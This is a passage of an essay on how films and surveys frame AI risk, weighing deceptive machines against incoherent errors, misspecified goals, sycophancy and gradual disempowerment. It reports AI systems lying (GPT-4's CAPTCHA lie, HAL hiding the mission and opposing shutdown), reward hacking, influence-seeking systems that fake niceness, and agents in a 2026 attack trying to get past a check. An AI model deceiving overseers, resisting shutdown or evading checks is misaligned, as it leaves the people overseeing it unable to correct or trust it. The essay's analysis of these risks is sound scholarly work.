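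This scenario depends largely on AI becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Another objection is that people would keep most of their votes and money in the early stages, when they could still use them to change course. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another. They show how people could fail to act in time, but not how likely that is.

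### The hot mess

A third group of researchers suspects that AI will fail by having no steady aim at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task again and again, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

- error = bias² + variance
- incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the error a model repeats on every attempt, and variance is the error that changes between attempts. Incoherence is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors are purely random.

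Suppose two models write code and researchers run two checks on it. The first model always passes one check and always fails the other, so its incoherence is 0. The second passes each check half the time, at random. Its error on each check is 0.5, made up of 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance, so its incoherence is 0.5. Both models fail half the checks on average, but only the first behaves as though it has a fixed, mistaken idea of the job.

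Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This is partly because hard tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although they scored about as well on average. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt, unlike HAL, who consistently opposes it.

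The results for larger models were less clear. Bigger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

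In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They don't think this makes AI safe, and they recommend more research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. The paper's measure of coherence also ignores how many errors a model makes, so a superb system whose few mistakes were random would count as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. A second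 critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, goes further and argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models.

The first critic accepts the finding about long tasks. But that finding comes from models of summer 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at long projects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together for days, which a hot mess could hardly have done. But they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had apparently never turned on.

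### Why deception might still be special

Someone who accepts all this can still think deception deserves the most attention, because it can hide the other failures from the people who would correct them.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed a model's rewards during training. Human raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as it could. The team was asleep and didn't notice until the training run was over. The failure was bad but very easy to spot once they looked. If the model had written harmless prose until its release, the team might have discovered the problem much later.

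Christiano makes a similar point about systems that seek influence. If people give more responsibility to systems that "seem nice", seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can root out such systems only if they know something the systems don't. Hägele and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it measures errors against a known right answer. A deceptive model that answered every test question correctly would have no errors to measure.

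This is a good reason to look hard for deception, but people can also see a problem and be unable to fix it. In the first part of Christiano's story, much of the public has a vague sense that something is wrong. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a firm or country that holds back loses ground to rivals that carry on. An honest machine could explain all this to its owners, and they might still feel they had no choice. A machine's random errors can also do harm that nobody can undo.

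People who study AI deception don't all think it is the main danger either. *Catastrophe through Chaos* comes from someone at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for scheming. The writer used to expect something like Christiano's story with scheming added much earlier, but now finds a more chaotic route to disaster more likely.

### What is missing for a storyteller

AISafety.info says that some dangerous kinds of misalignment "would not make for interesting media" and so appear less often in stories, but it doesn't say which kinds. A story about a lie usually has someone who knows the truth, a turning point and a victim the audience can see. Failures without a liar often lack at least one of these.

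| Failure | Someone who knows the truth | A moment of change | A visible victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | Nobody, until it goes wrong | Yes, when the wish comes true | Usually the person who made the wish |
| Reward hacking | Only someone who checks the work | Only if someone checks | Often nobody in particular |
| Sycophancy | Perhaps a worried friend | Seldom | The user, who is enjoying it |
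| Incoherent error | Nobody, as there is no plan to discover | Yes, the accident | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many suspect it, but nobody is sure | None | Everyone, though many feel richer |

The table leaves out the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's second part because they have all three elements. They know what they are doing, they turn on people at a particular time, and the results are obvious.

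Misspecified goals have nearly everything a writer needs, and people told stories about them long before there were computers. AISafety.info mentions King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The apprentice's enchanted broom fetches water because he told it to, not because it has a secret plan, and the scene gets more exciting as the room fills up. So a failure doesn't always need a deceiver to work on stage.

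Incoherent error is harder to dramatize. An audience can see an accident, but one that nobody could have foreseen gives the story no suspense beforehand and nothing to work out afterwards. The writer can create suspense without a deceiver by letting viewers know that the machine is unreliable, as Hitchcock let them see the bomb.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of these failures to dramatize, because it has no single moment to build towards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event. But it also describes how small disruptions may weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe, and a screenwriter could begin with that event. Christiano suggests another possible scene, in which military leaders give an order, their automated forces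 ignore it, and the leaders discover that they have lost control, perhaps years earlier.

### Chernobyl: a fault and the people who hid it

Craig Mazin used a discovery of this kind in *Chernobyl* (2019), a five-part television series about the 1986 nuclear accident. The reactor explodes in the first few minutes, and viewers spend the rest of the series learning why it exploded.

At first the men in charge refuse to believe that the reactor core is gone, even when workers who have seen the damage tell them. Officials take comfort from a radiation reading of 3.6 roentgen per hour, but that is the highest number the available meters can show, and the true level is thousands of times higher. This is a good example of how measurements can mislead, and Mazin makes it frightening by showing the men standing near the reactor.

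In the last episode, the chemist Valery Legasov explains the accident to a court, using red cards for whatever speeds up the reaction and blue cards for whatever slows it down. During a delayed safety test, the operators let the power fall too far, then pulled out nearly all the control rods to bring it back. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, all the rods went back in at once. Their graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction, and the reactor blew up. The Soviet authorities had known about this flaw and kept it secret.

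The failure drives the plot, but much of the drama comes from the lies. Mazin opens with Legasov recording his account on tape and asking what lies cost. Mazin also departed from history to put someone who knows the truth in every important room. The real Legasov didn't attend the trial, and Ulana Khomyuk, the physicist who investigates with him, is an invented character who represents many scientists.

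The cover-up was real, however, and it helped cause the accident. The operators pressed the button to stop the reactor, and nobody had told them that it might do the opposite. HAL's superiors similarly gave him orders that they kept from his crew. *Chernobyl* therefore illustrates the argument that deception is special. Engineers can correct a dangerous design, but here the state had hidden the danger from the people running the reactor.

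### Margin Call: a night of bad arithmetic

J. C. Chandor's *Margin Call* (2011) has less lying at the start. It takes place over about 24 hours at an investment bank as the 2008 financial crisis begins. The bank fires Eric Dale, who works in risk management, and on his way out he hands a memory stick to a junior colleague, Peter Sullivan. That night Sullivan finishes Dale's calculations and finds that the bank has borrowed so much to buy mortgage-backed securities that a modest fall in their price would cost more than the whole bank is worth.

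The danger has built up slowly, but Sullivan discovers it in one evening, so Chandor can make the discovery the turning point instead of the failure. Sullivan tells his boss, who tells his own boss, and so on up to the chief executive, John Tuld, who flies in by helicopter and asks for an explanation simple enough for a small child or a golden retriever. Each executive needs the problem explained, so the audience hears it several times without a lecture. Suzy Shepherd had to give Max a long speech in *Writing Doom* for much the same purpose, but the bankers have a more urgent reason to listen.

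Deceit becomes important in the second half. Tuld decides to sell everything in the morning, before the buyers learn what it is really worth. Sam Rogers, who runs the trading floor, objects that this will ruin the firm's reputation and the market, but he goes along with it. Senior people had also been warned earlier and carried on. But the sale is a response to the failure and didn't cause it.

Tuld says his business rewards those who are first, and the bank won't survive unless it sells before everyone else. This is close to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people make things worse because someone else would do it if they didn't. The film shows almost nothing of the victims. The buyers are voices on the telephone, and the families who will lose their homes never appear. Chandor can leave them out because his audience in 2011 already knew what had happened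 to them. A film about a future AI crisis would have to show or describe its victims.

*Margin Call* cost $3.5 million and earned $19.5 million at the box office. It is mostly people talking in offices at night, so a slow technical failure doesn't have to be expensive to film.

### Mercy: a judge that gets it wrong

The AI judge in *Mercy* (2026) doesn't lie, but it may kill an innocent man. According to The Rakyat Post's *Chris Pratt Duels A Humanoid ChatGPT In ‘Mercy’*, police detective Chris Raven wakes up strapped to a chair in 2029, on trial for murdering his wife. He has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to the judge, Maddox, or die. Raven supported the creation of this court. There is blood on his shirt, and he had been drinking and can't remember what happened.

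This solves most of the problems in the table. The error threatens one man, who is on screen throughout, and the deadline is as clear as Hitchcock's clock. Maddox has no hidden aims and gradually accepts that Raven is innocent.

But the plot doesn't rest on the machine's mistake alone. If Raven didn't kill his wife, somebody else presumably did and is letting him take the blame, so the film is partly a murder mystery with a human culprit. The Rakyat Post also hints that someone close to him betrays his trust. The reviewer found the last 20 minutes the weakest, including Raven's remark that humans and AI both make mistakes and must learn from them.

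A real court system would probably fail in a duller way. The same review describes an experiment from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Talking to Strangers*, in which an AI tool used the records of 554,689 defendants in New York to choose 400,000 to release on bail. Those defendants were 25% less likely to offend before their trials than the 400,000 whom human judges had released. That may be an improvement, but the tool would still keep some people in jail who would have done no harm. Nobody could identify them, because we never find out what someone kept in jail would have done if released. *Mercy* avoids this problem because its plot involves a case in which Raven can prove the judge wrong.

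### Artificial: the liar runs the company

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, which premiered at the New York Film Festival in autumn 2026 and is due in cinemas on 25 December, is about the people who make AI. Simon Rich's script follows the researcher Ilya Sutskever from his early work with Geoffrey Hinton to OpenAI, where he helps remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but Altman returns.

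The real story of OpenAI includes a failure that didn't require anyone to lie. The organization began as a non-profit meant to develop AI responsibly, but it needed a lot of money for computing and had powerful competitors. Well-meaning people might have made many of the same choices under that pressure. The film includes some of this. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* says that the film's Elon Musk leaves OpenAI because progress is too slow and rivals may get there first.

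Going by the reviews, though, a person's deceit drives most of the plot. The Daily Beast describes the film's Altman as a manipulative liar and "the perfect reflection of his duplicitous A.I." TheWrap calls him a master of seduction and says that Sutskever is "incapable of lying". This is rather like *Ex Machina*, with Altman as Ava and Sutskever as Caleb, who realises too late what he has helped to set free. The reviews describe characters in a film that its critics call scathing, so they aren't evidence about the real men.

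ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) says the film's whole argument is that AI is dangerous because of its creators' moral failures. It finds this too simple, in a story where nearly everything is black and white. A good chief executive would face the same competitors and need the same computers as a bad one, so someone who blames the bad one may expect too much from a replacement.

News reports had already told the story of Altman's removal in a similar way. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that they turned it into a corporate drama about leadership and gave AI safety little attention. Guadagnino's version at least brings the danger back, though it relies on a charming villain to do so.

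### Her: nobody has to lie

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) involves hardly any deceit. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living, buys a talking operating system that calls itself Samantha. She sorts his email, makes him laugh and encourages him, and they fall in love. One day she stops responding, and he runs through the city in a panic. When she comes back, he sits on the steps of a subway station and asks whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

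She has kept this from him, but she tells him the truth when he asks, and nothing suggests that her affection was a trick. She has outgrown him. Soon afterwards she and all the other operating systems leave for somewhere that humans can't follow. The company that sold them presumably didn't intend this, so it counts as misalignment, but not as a treacherous turn.

The failure itself drives this plot. Kulveit and colleagues write that machines may come to provide companionship, among other things, better than people do, and Jonze shows how pleasant that could be. As Theodore sits on the steps, he notices that nearly everyone walking past is talking to a device too. Jonze uses this one shot to suggest, without explanation, that a whole society is changing.

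Jonze makes the change easier to follow by telling it as a love story. A romance has turning points, such as the first night together, the jealousy and the break-up, and the audience can watch the face of a victim, Theodore. The story also has a clean ending, in which the machines leave and Theodore writes to his former wife and sits on a roof with a human friend. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would be harder to end, because its machines stay and remain useful.

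## Does deception in fiction crowd out other AI risks?

*Her* holds an audience with an AI that hardly deceives anyone, but it may be an exception. A common complaint about films is that their treacherous machines leave people little room to think about what else could go wrong with AI. If so, deception is crowding out other risks by making people less aware of them or less concerned about them.

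The complaint that deception in fiction crowds out other AI risks depends on three claims: films show AI deceiving people more often than failing in other ways, viewers take some of their beliefs about real AI from those films, and those beliefs displace beliefs about other risks. If any of the three is false, deceptive AI may still be a cliché in film, but it isn't crowding out other risks in this way.

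### Counting villains

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 134 popular science-fiction titles and found 108 different robots, including HAL, Ava, Samantha from *Her* and STEM from *Upgrade*. It classed each robot as good, evil, both, neutral or a mere tool. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners.

None of these categories is deception. Saffari and colleagues come closest when they remark that an android passing as a human is one of the most common puzzles in science-fiction films and often provides a surprise twist. Loyalty is a poor substitute, because a robot can attack its owner without having lied. It can also lie out of loyalty, as HAL does when he follows orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman.

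Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to read more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia. It found an AI character in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade. About half of the AIs were villains, a proportion that has barely changed in seventy years. But the model only classified each AI as friend or foe. Plot summaries are also likely to mention a murderous robot and leave out software that slowly makes everyone dependent on it, so this method could easily miss the failures that critics say are missing from films.

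Dieter and Gessler (2021), in *A preferred reality*, come closer to the claim. They write that earlier research identifies frequent portrayals of robots and AI as "deceptive, aggressive monsters". The phrase combines deception with aggression, and the difference matters here.

Suppose that 100 films feature an AI and that 50 of the AIs are villains. If 30 of those villains lie to somebody, and ten other films show an AI failing without a deceiver, then deception is three times as common as these other failures. If only ten of the villains lie and the other 40 simply attack people, then the typical AI villain is openly violent, and critics of the lying machine are objecting to the less common cliché. Both versions fit the published counts. Choosing between them would require a record of what goes wrong in each film and, preferably, how many people saw it.

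### What viewers take home

Films plausibly affect what people believe. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on cognitive and social psychology to argue that fiction can change which technological developments people think are likely and how much weight they give to different risks.

In a study published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this idea on the debate over banning autonomous weapons. As they explain on Good Authority, a political science website, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. They also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

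Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the keenest fans were even more opposed when they were asked the film questions first.

Fans may differ from other people for reasons unrelated to films, so their greater opposition is weak evidence of an effect. The reminder is better evidence because it was randomly assigned, but it affected only a small part of the audience. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for the campaign against these weapons didn't depend on whether she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it neutrally. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already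 had.

These results count against the idea that any mention of a killer robot frightens the public. They are less useful for measuring the effect of decades of films. Nearly every American adult must have come across the Terminator in some form, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People can also absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it.

Robot films don't all shift attitudes in the same direction either. Riek, Adams and Robinson, in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more of them felt more positive about robots, and *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* seemed to improve attitudes most. People who already like robots probably watch more films about them, so the films may not have caused the difference. But if frightening robots in films change people's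 attitudes, lovable ones probably do too.

### The scary robots survey

A British survey published in 2019 gives more detail about which dangers people had in mind. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal questioned 1,078 people, a sample chosen and weighted to represent the country. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 people answered. About 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots.

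Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because they had just been asked to explain the phrase in its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say these numbers are too small to support any conclusion about the influence of films.

They then showed people four hopes and four fears about AI and asked whether they had heard of each one in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether it was likely to come true. These were the answers for the four fears:

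| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Cater to our desires so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

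People seem able to worry about an unfamiliar AI failure as soon as someone describes it to them. Only a fifth of people recognised the third fear, which is roughly the story of *Her*, yet half were concerned about it, slightly more than were concerned about computers gaining power over us. If fiction had crowded out the quieter dangers, we might expect people not to worry about the ones they had seldom heard of.

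Perceived likelihood follows familiarity much more closely. The more people had heard of a fear, the more of them thought it would come true. *Learning From Fiction* would predict this, although people may hear more about a danger because it is more likely. The survey also asked about media and conversation in general, so a newspaper article on automation counted as much as a film.

None of the eight statements mentions deception. Someone who ticked "likely" for computers becoming more powerful than us might have been thinking of a treacherous turn, or of institutions handing computers one decision after another.

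Critics of film robots can also point to a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that Britons were more frightened of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This may be because films have taught people to fear machines with bodies, but people know without films that a car can run them over.

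All this research predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has a source of beliefs about AI that few of these respondents had, and has probably seen it make mistakes and agree with things it shouldn't. Films may therefore matter less than they did, or they might instead affect how people interpret the chatbot's behavior, for example by making an error look like a lie.

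### A sudden ice age

Climate change, like AI risk, has a slow version and a cinematic one. In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down a North Atlantic ocean current, which sets off extreme weather around the world and then a new ice age. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, researchers planned three national surveys before, during and after the film's release. They expected the film to make people think climate change was more likely and more severe, and to replace the idea of gradual warming with one of abrupt catastrophe.

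This second prediction closely resembles the worry about AI. Just as a person who expects an ice age next week may not worry about a slightly warmer summer, a person who expects a robot to betray her may not notice that she now lets it make most of her decisions.

In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz compared Americans who had seen the film with those who hadn't and found that the moviegoers were more worried about climate change. Some of them were probably more worried to begin with, since people choose which films to see. German viewers came away thinking climate change was less probable, possibly because the film's sudden freeze didn't match the slow warming they had heard about, but they were more willing to act or to demand political action.

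A disaster film can apparently affect how people think about a real danger, and not always in the way its makers would expect. The German reaction is more troubling for anyone who wants to teach the public about AI through thrillers, because a viewer who finds a film's version of a danger ridiculous may also take the real danger less seriously.

### Five headlines

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial is also claiming that one topic crowds out others, in this case catastrophe in general.

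In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years,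 and how significant it would be if it did, although not every experiment included every question.

As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered the ratings for those harms. The table shows how the ratings for immediate harms differed from those given by people who read nothing.

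| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what distraction would cause, but most are small enough to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the results for this. After the adjustment, only the 0.18 increase in February remains clearly significant.

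Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like crowding out, and it narrowly misses the threshold after the adjustment. It didn't appear again in June, with a larger sample. But half the participants in May were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, while everyone in June was American and rated all the statements. Chance is the simplest explanation for the fall, but the June result doesn't completely rule out a small effect in Britain.

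People who had read no headlines thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. After more than half a century of HAL and the Terminator, Americans still thought bias, misinformation and lost jobs were more likely than extinction. If films had pushed those worries out, we would expect the reverse.

In a cautious statement from the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, draws a more general conclusion from the study. It accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another, but says we should normally assume that claims of such displacement are false.

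### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The distraction argument relies on what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the idea that people can worry about only so much at once, so a new fear reduces their concern about older ones. If this applied to AI, the headlines about extinction should have lowered concern about bias and jobs. The fall in May fits the idea, but nearly everything else in the experiments goes against it.

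Worries about AI might add up instead of competing, because they have more in common than separate worries like losing your job and losing an election. Someone who learns that engineers can't fully control a powerful AI system has a new reason to doubt the software that screens job applications.

Even if worry has no fixed limit, time and money are limited, so a film about AI deception could draw them away from other AI risks without making anyone less worried about those risks. Suppose a viewer rates her worry about AI deception and gradual disempowerment at 5 out of 10 each. After she watches *Ex Machina*, her rating for deception rises to 8 and the other stays at 5. In an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, this would count as no distraction, because her worry about disempowerment hasn't fallen. But if she divides £100 of donations in proportion to her ratings, the amount for disempowerment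 falls from £50 to about £38. A government with a fixed number of inspectors could shift them in the same way.

Hoes and Gilardi included some questions about ranking the risks and supporting petitions and policies, but their case against distraction is based on the separate ratings of each risk. Those ratings are the right measure of whether people stop caring about a danger, but they are less helpful for predicting which danger people will choose to address when they can't address them all.

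### The question the headlines leave open

Another limitation is that the experiments compared existential risk with immediate harm. These are groups of outcomes, while deception, the danger in a film like *Ex Machina*, is one way a system can reach an outcome. A treacherous turn and gradual disempowerment could both end with humans permanently losing control, so both are existential risks. A headline about extinction might make people more worried about either or both. The experiments didn't measure these worries separately, so they can't show whether fear of a lying machine makes people less alert to slow dependence.

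Asking about immediate harms doesn't separate the failures either. A hiring program may reject women because its makers gave it a badly chosen goal, and a chatbot may spread misinformation because it agrees with whatever its users say. A survey could list these harms as "bias" and "misinformation", and people could be very worried about them without knowing what causes them.

Reading five headlines is also a milder treatment than watching a film and spending two hours hoping that Caleb will get Ava out. The participants answered straight away, so we don't know what they thought a month later. Those in the comparison group had presumably seen as many robot films as everybody else, so the experiment measured the effect of a little more alarm on people who had already been exposed to it for years.

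More recent work suggests that frightening stories about extinction affect people less than either side tends to assume. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when a message is about personal matters such as job loss, damaged relationships or mental health. Campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and the researchers suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives.

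Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to get involved, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works. Their result makes it harder to believe that stories about the end of the world have crowded out more immediate worries. It also suggests that sycophancy would make a promising story. A chatbot that tells a lonely person whatever he wants to hear could easily affect his relationships and mental health without anyone in the story deliberately lying to him.

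### A character instead of a system

The critics can accept all of this and still have a good argument, which is that films teach people to look for a character when they should look at a system. This could happen even if people still care about other dangers. A viewer who has learned to ask what the machine secretly wants may not ask who built it, who profits from it, what it is measuring or whether anyone can still manage without it.

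For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from fields as varied as computing and literature in the summer of 2020. The interviewees thought the dominant stories about AI mislead the public and distract it from current problems. When discussing science fiction, they mentioned *The Terminator* most, followed by HAL. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Several said the designers, programmers and operators are usually invisible in such films, which makes it easy to blame the machine for what people did.

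Another interviewee pointed out that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. That is a fair warning about any danger that makes a good scene. Another suggestion was to replace the word "AI" in a story with "software" and see whether the story still makes sense. *Ex Machina* would fail this test badly, because hardly anyone would fall in love with software or worry about whether it had a right to leave.

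Popular accounts of real incidents partly support the critics. In retelling the Hugging Face attack and GPT-4's CAPTCHA lie, people turned a system and its operators into a single cunning character. They may not have learned this from films, though, because people told stories about cunning foxes long before robots existed.

The case has weaknesses too. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves, and they didn't interview the public. One of their interviewees also undercuts the argument. HAL in *2001* is one of cinema's most famous deceivers, yet this expert described the film as being about a specification error, in which the system put the mission ahead of the crew's lives. The film evidently allows that reading, though most viewers may need some help to reach it.

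### What *Ex Machina* might add

Defenders of a film like *Ex Machina* can argue that Ava is dangerous because of what she says and what she understands about the person listening, whereas the familiar screen robot, with its metal bones and gun, was dangerous because it was strong. Ava is surely a better starting point for anyone who wants the public to think about a chatbot that manipulates people. Stat Significant, which finds most screen AI tiresome, names *Ex Machina* and *Her* as films that occasionally offer a fresh perspective.

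The complaint about invisible designers doesn't apply to Garland's film either. Nathan is on screen for much of it. His conduct could leave a viewer worried about surveillance, unaccountable founders and badly chosen measures of success, all of which are concerns even without a machine that lies.

The film could also get people interested in the subject. Somebody who has never thought about AI safety is unlikely to begin with an essay on gradual disempowerment, but might read one after arguing about Ava on the way home. Bruce Reed said that *Dead Reckoning* added to President Biden's worries. In Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment, reading about catastrophe likewise made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause everyday harms as well.

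Defenders have no direct evidence that *Ex Machina* does this. Viewers may decide that Nathan was a monster and that a decent employer would have been safe, or they may remember only the beautiful robot. If Ava replaces the Terminator in people's minds, that is an improvement, but it still exchanges one character for another and doesn't fully answer the critics.

An experiment could test the two positions against each other. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch *Ex Machina*, *Her* or a film with no AI in it. A month later, everyone would read four short reports. In one, a machine lies to its testers. In the others, a chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision, a program cheats on its performance measure, and a company gradually hands its decisions to software until nobody there can make them. They would say how serious each case was, explain in their own words what had gone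 wrong, and divide a fixed budget among the four.

If the critics are right, people who had seen *Ex Machina* would spend more of the budget on the liar and less on the company. If the defenders are right, the *Ex Machina* viewers would take all four cases more seriously than people who had watched the film without AI. Both could happen at once, so the viewers' explanations might be the most useful result. A viewer who read that a chatbot had flattered a user and decided that it must have been planning something would have learned to look for a scheming character where there wasn't one, however worried she was about the other three cases.
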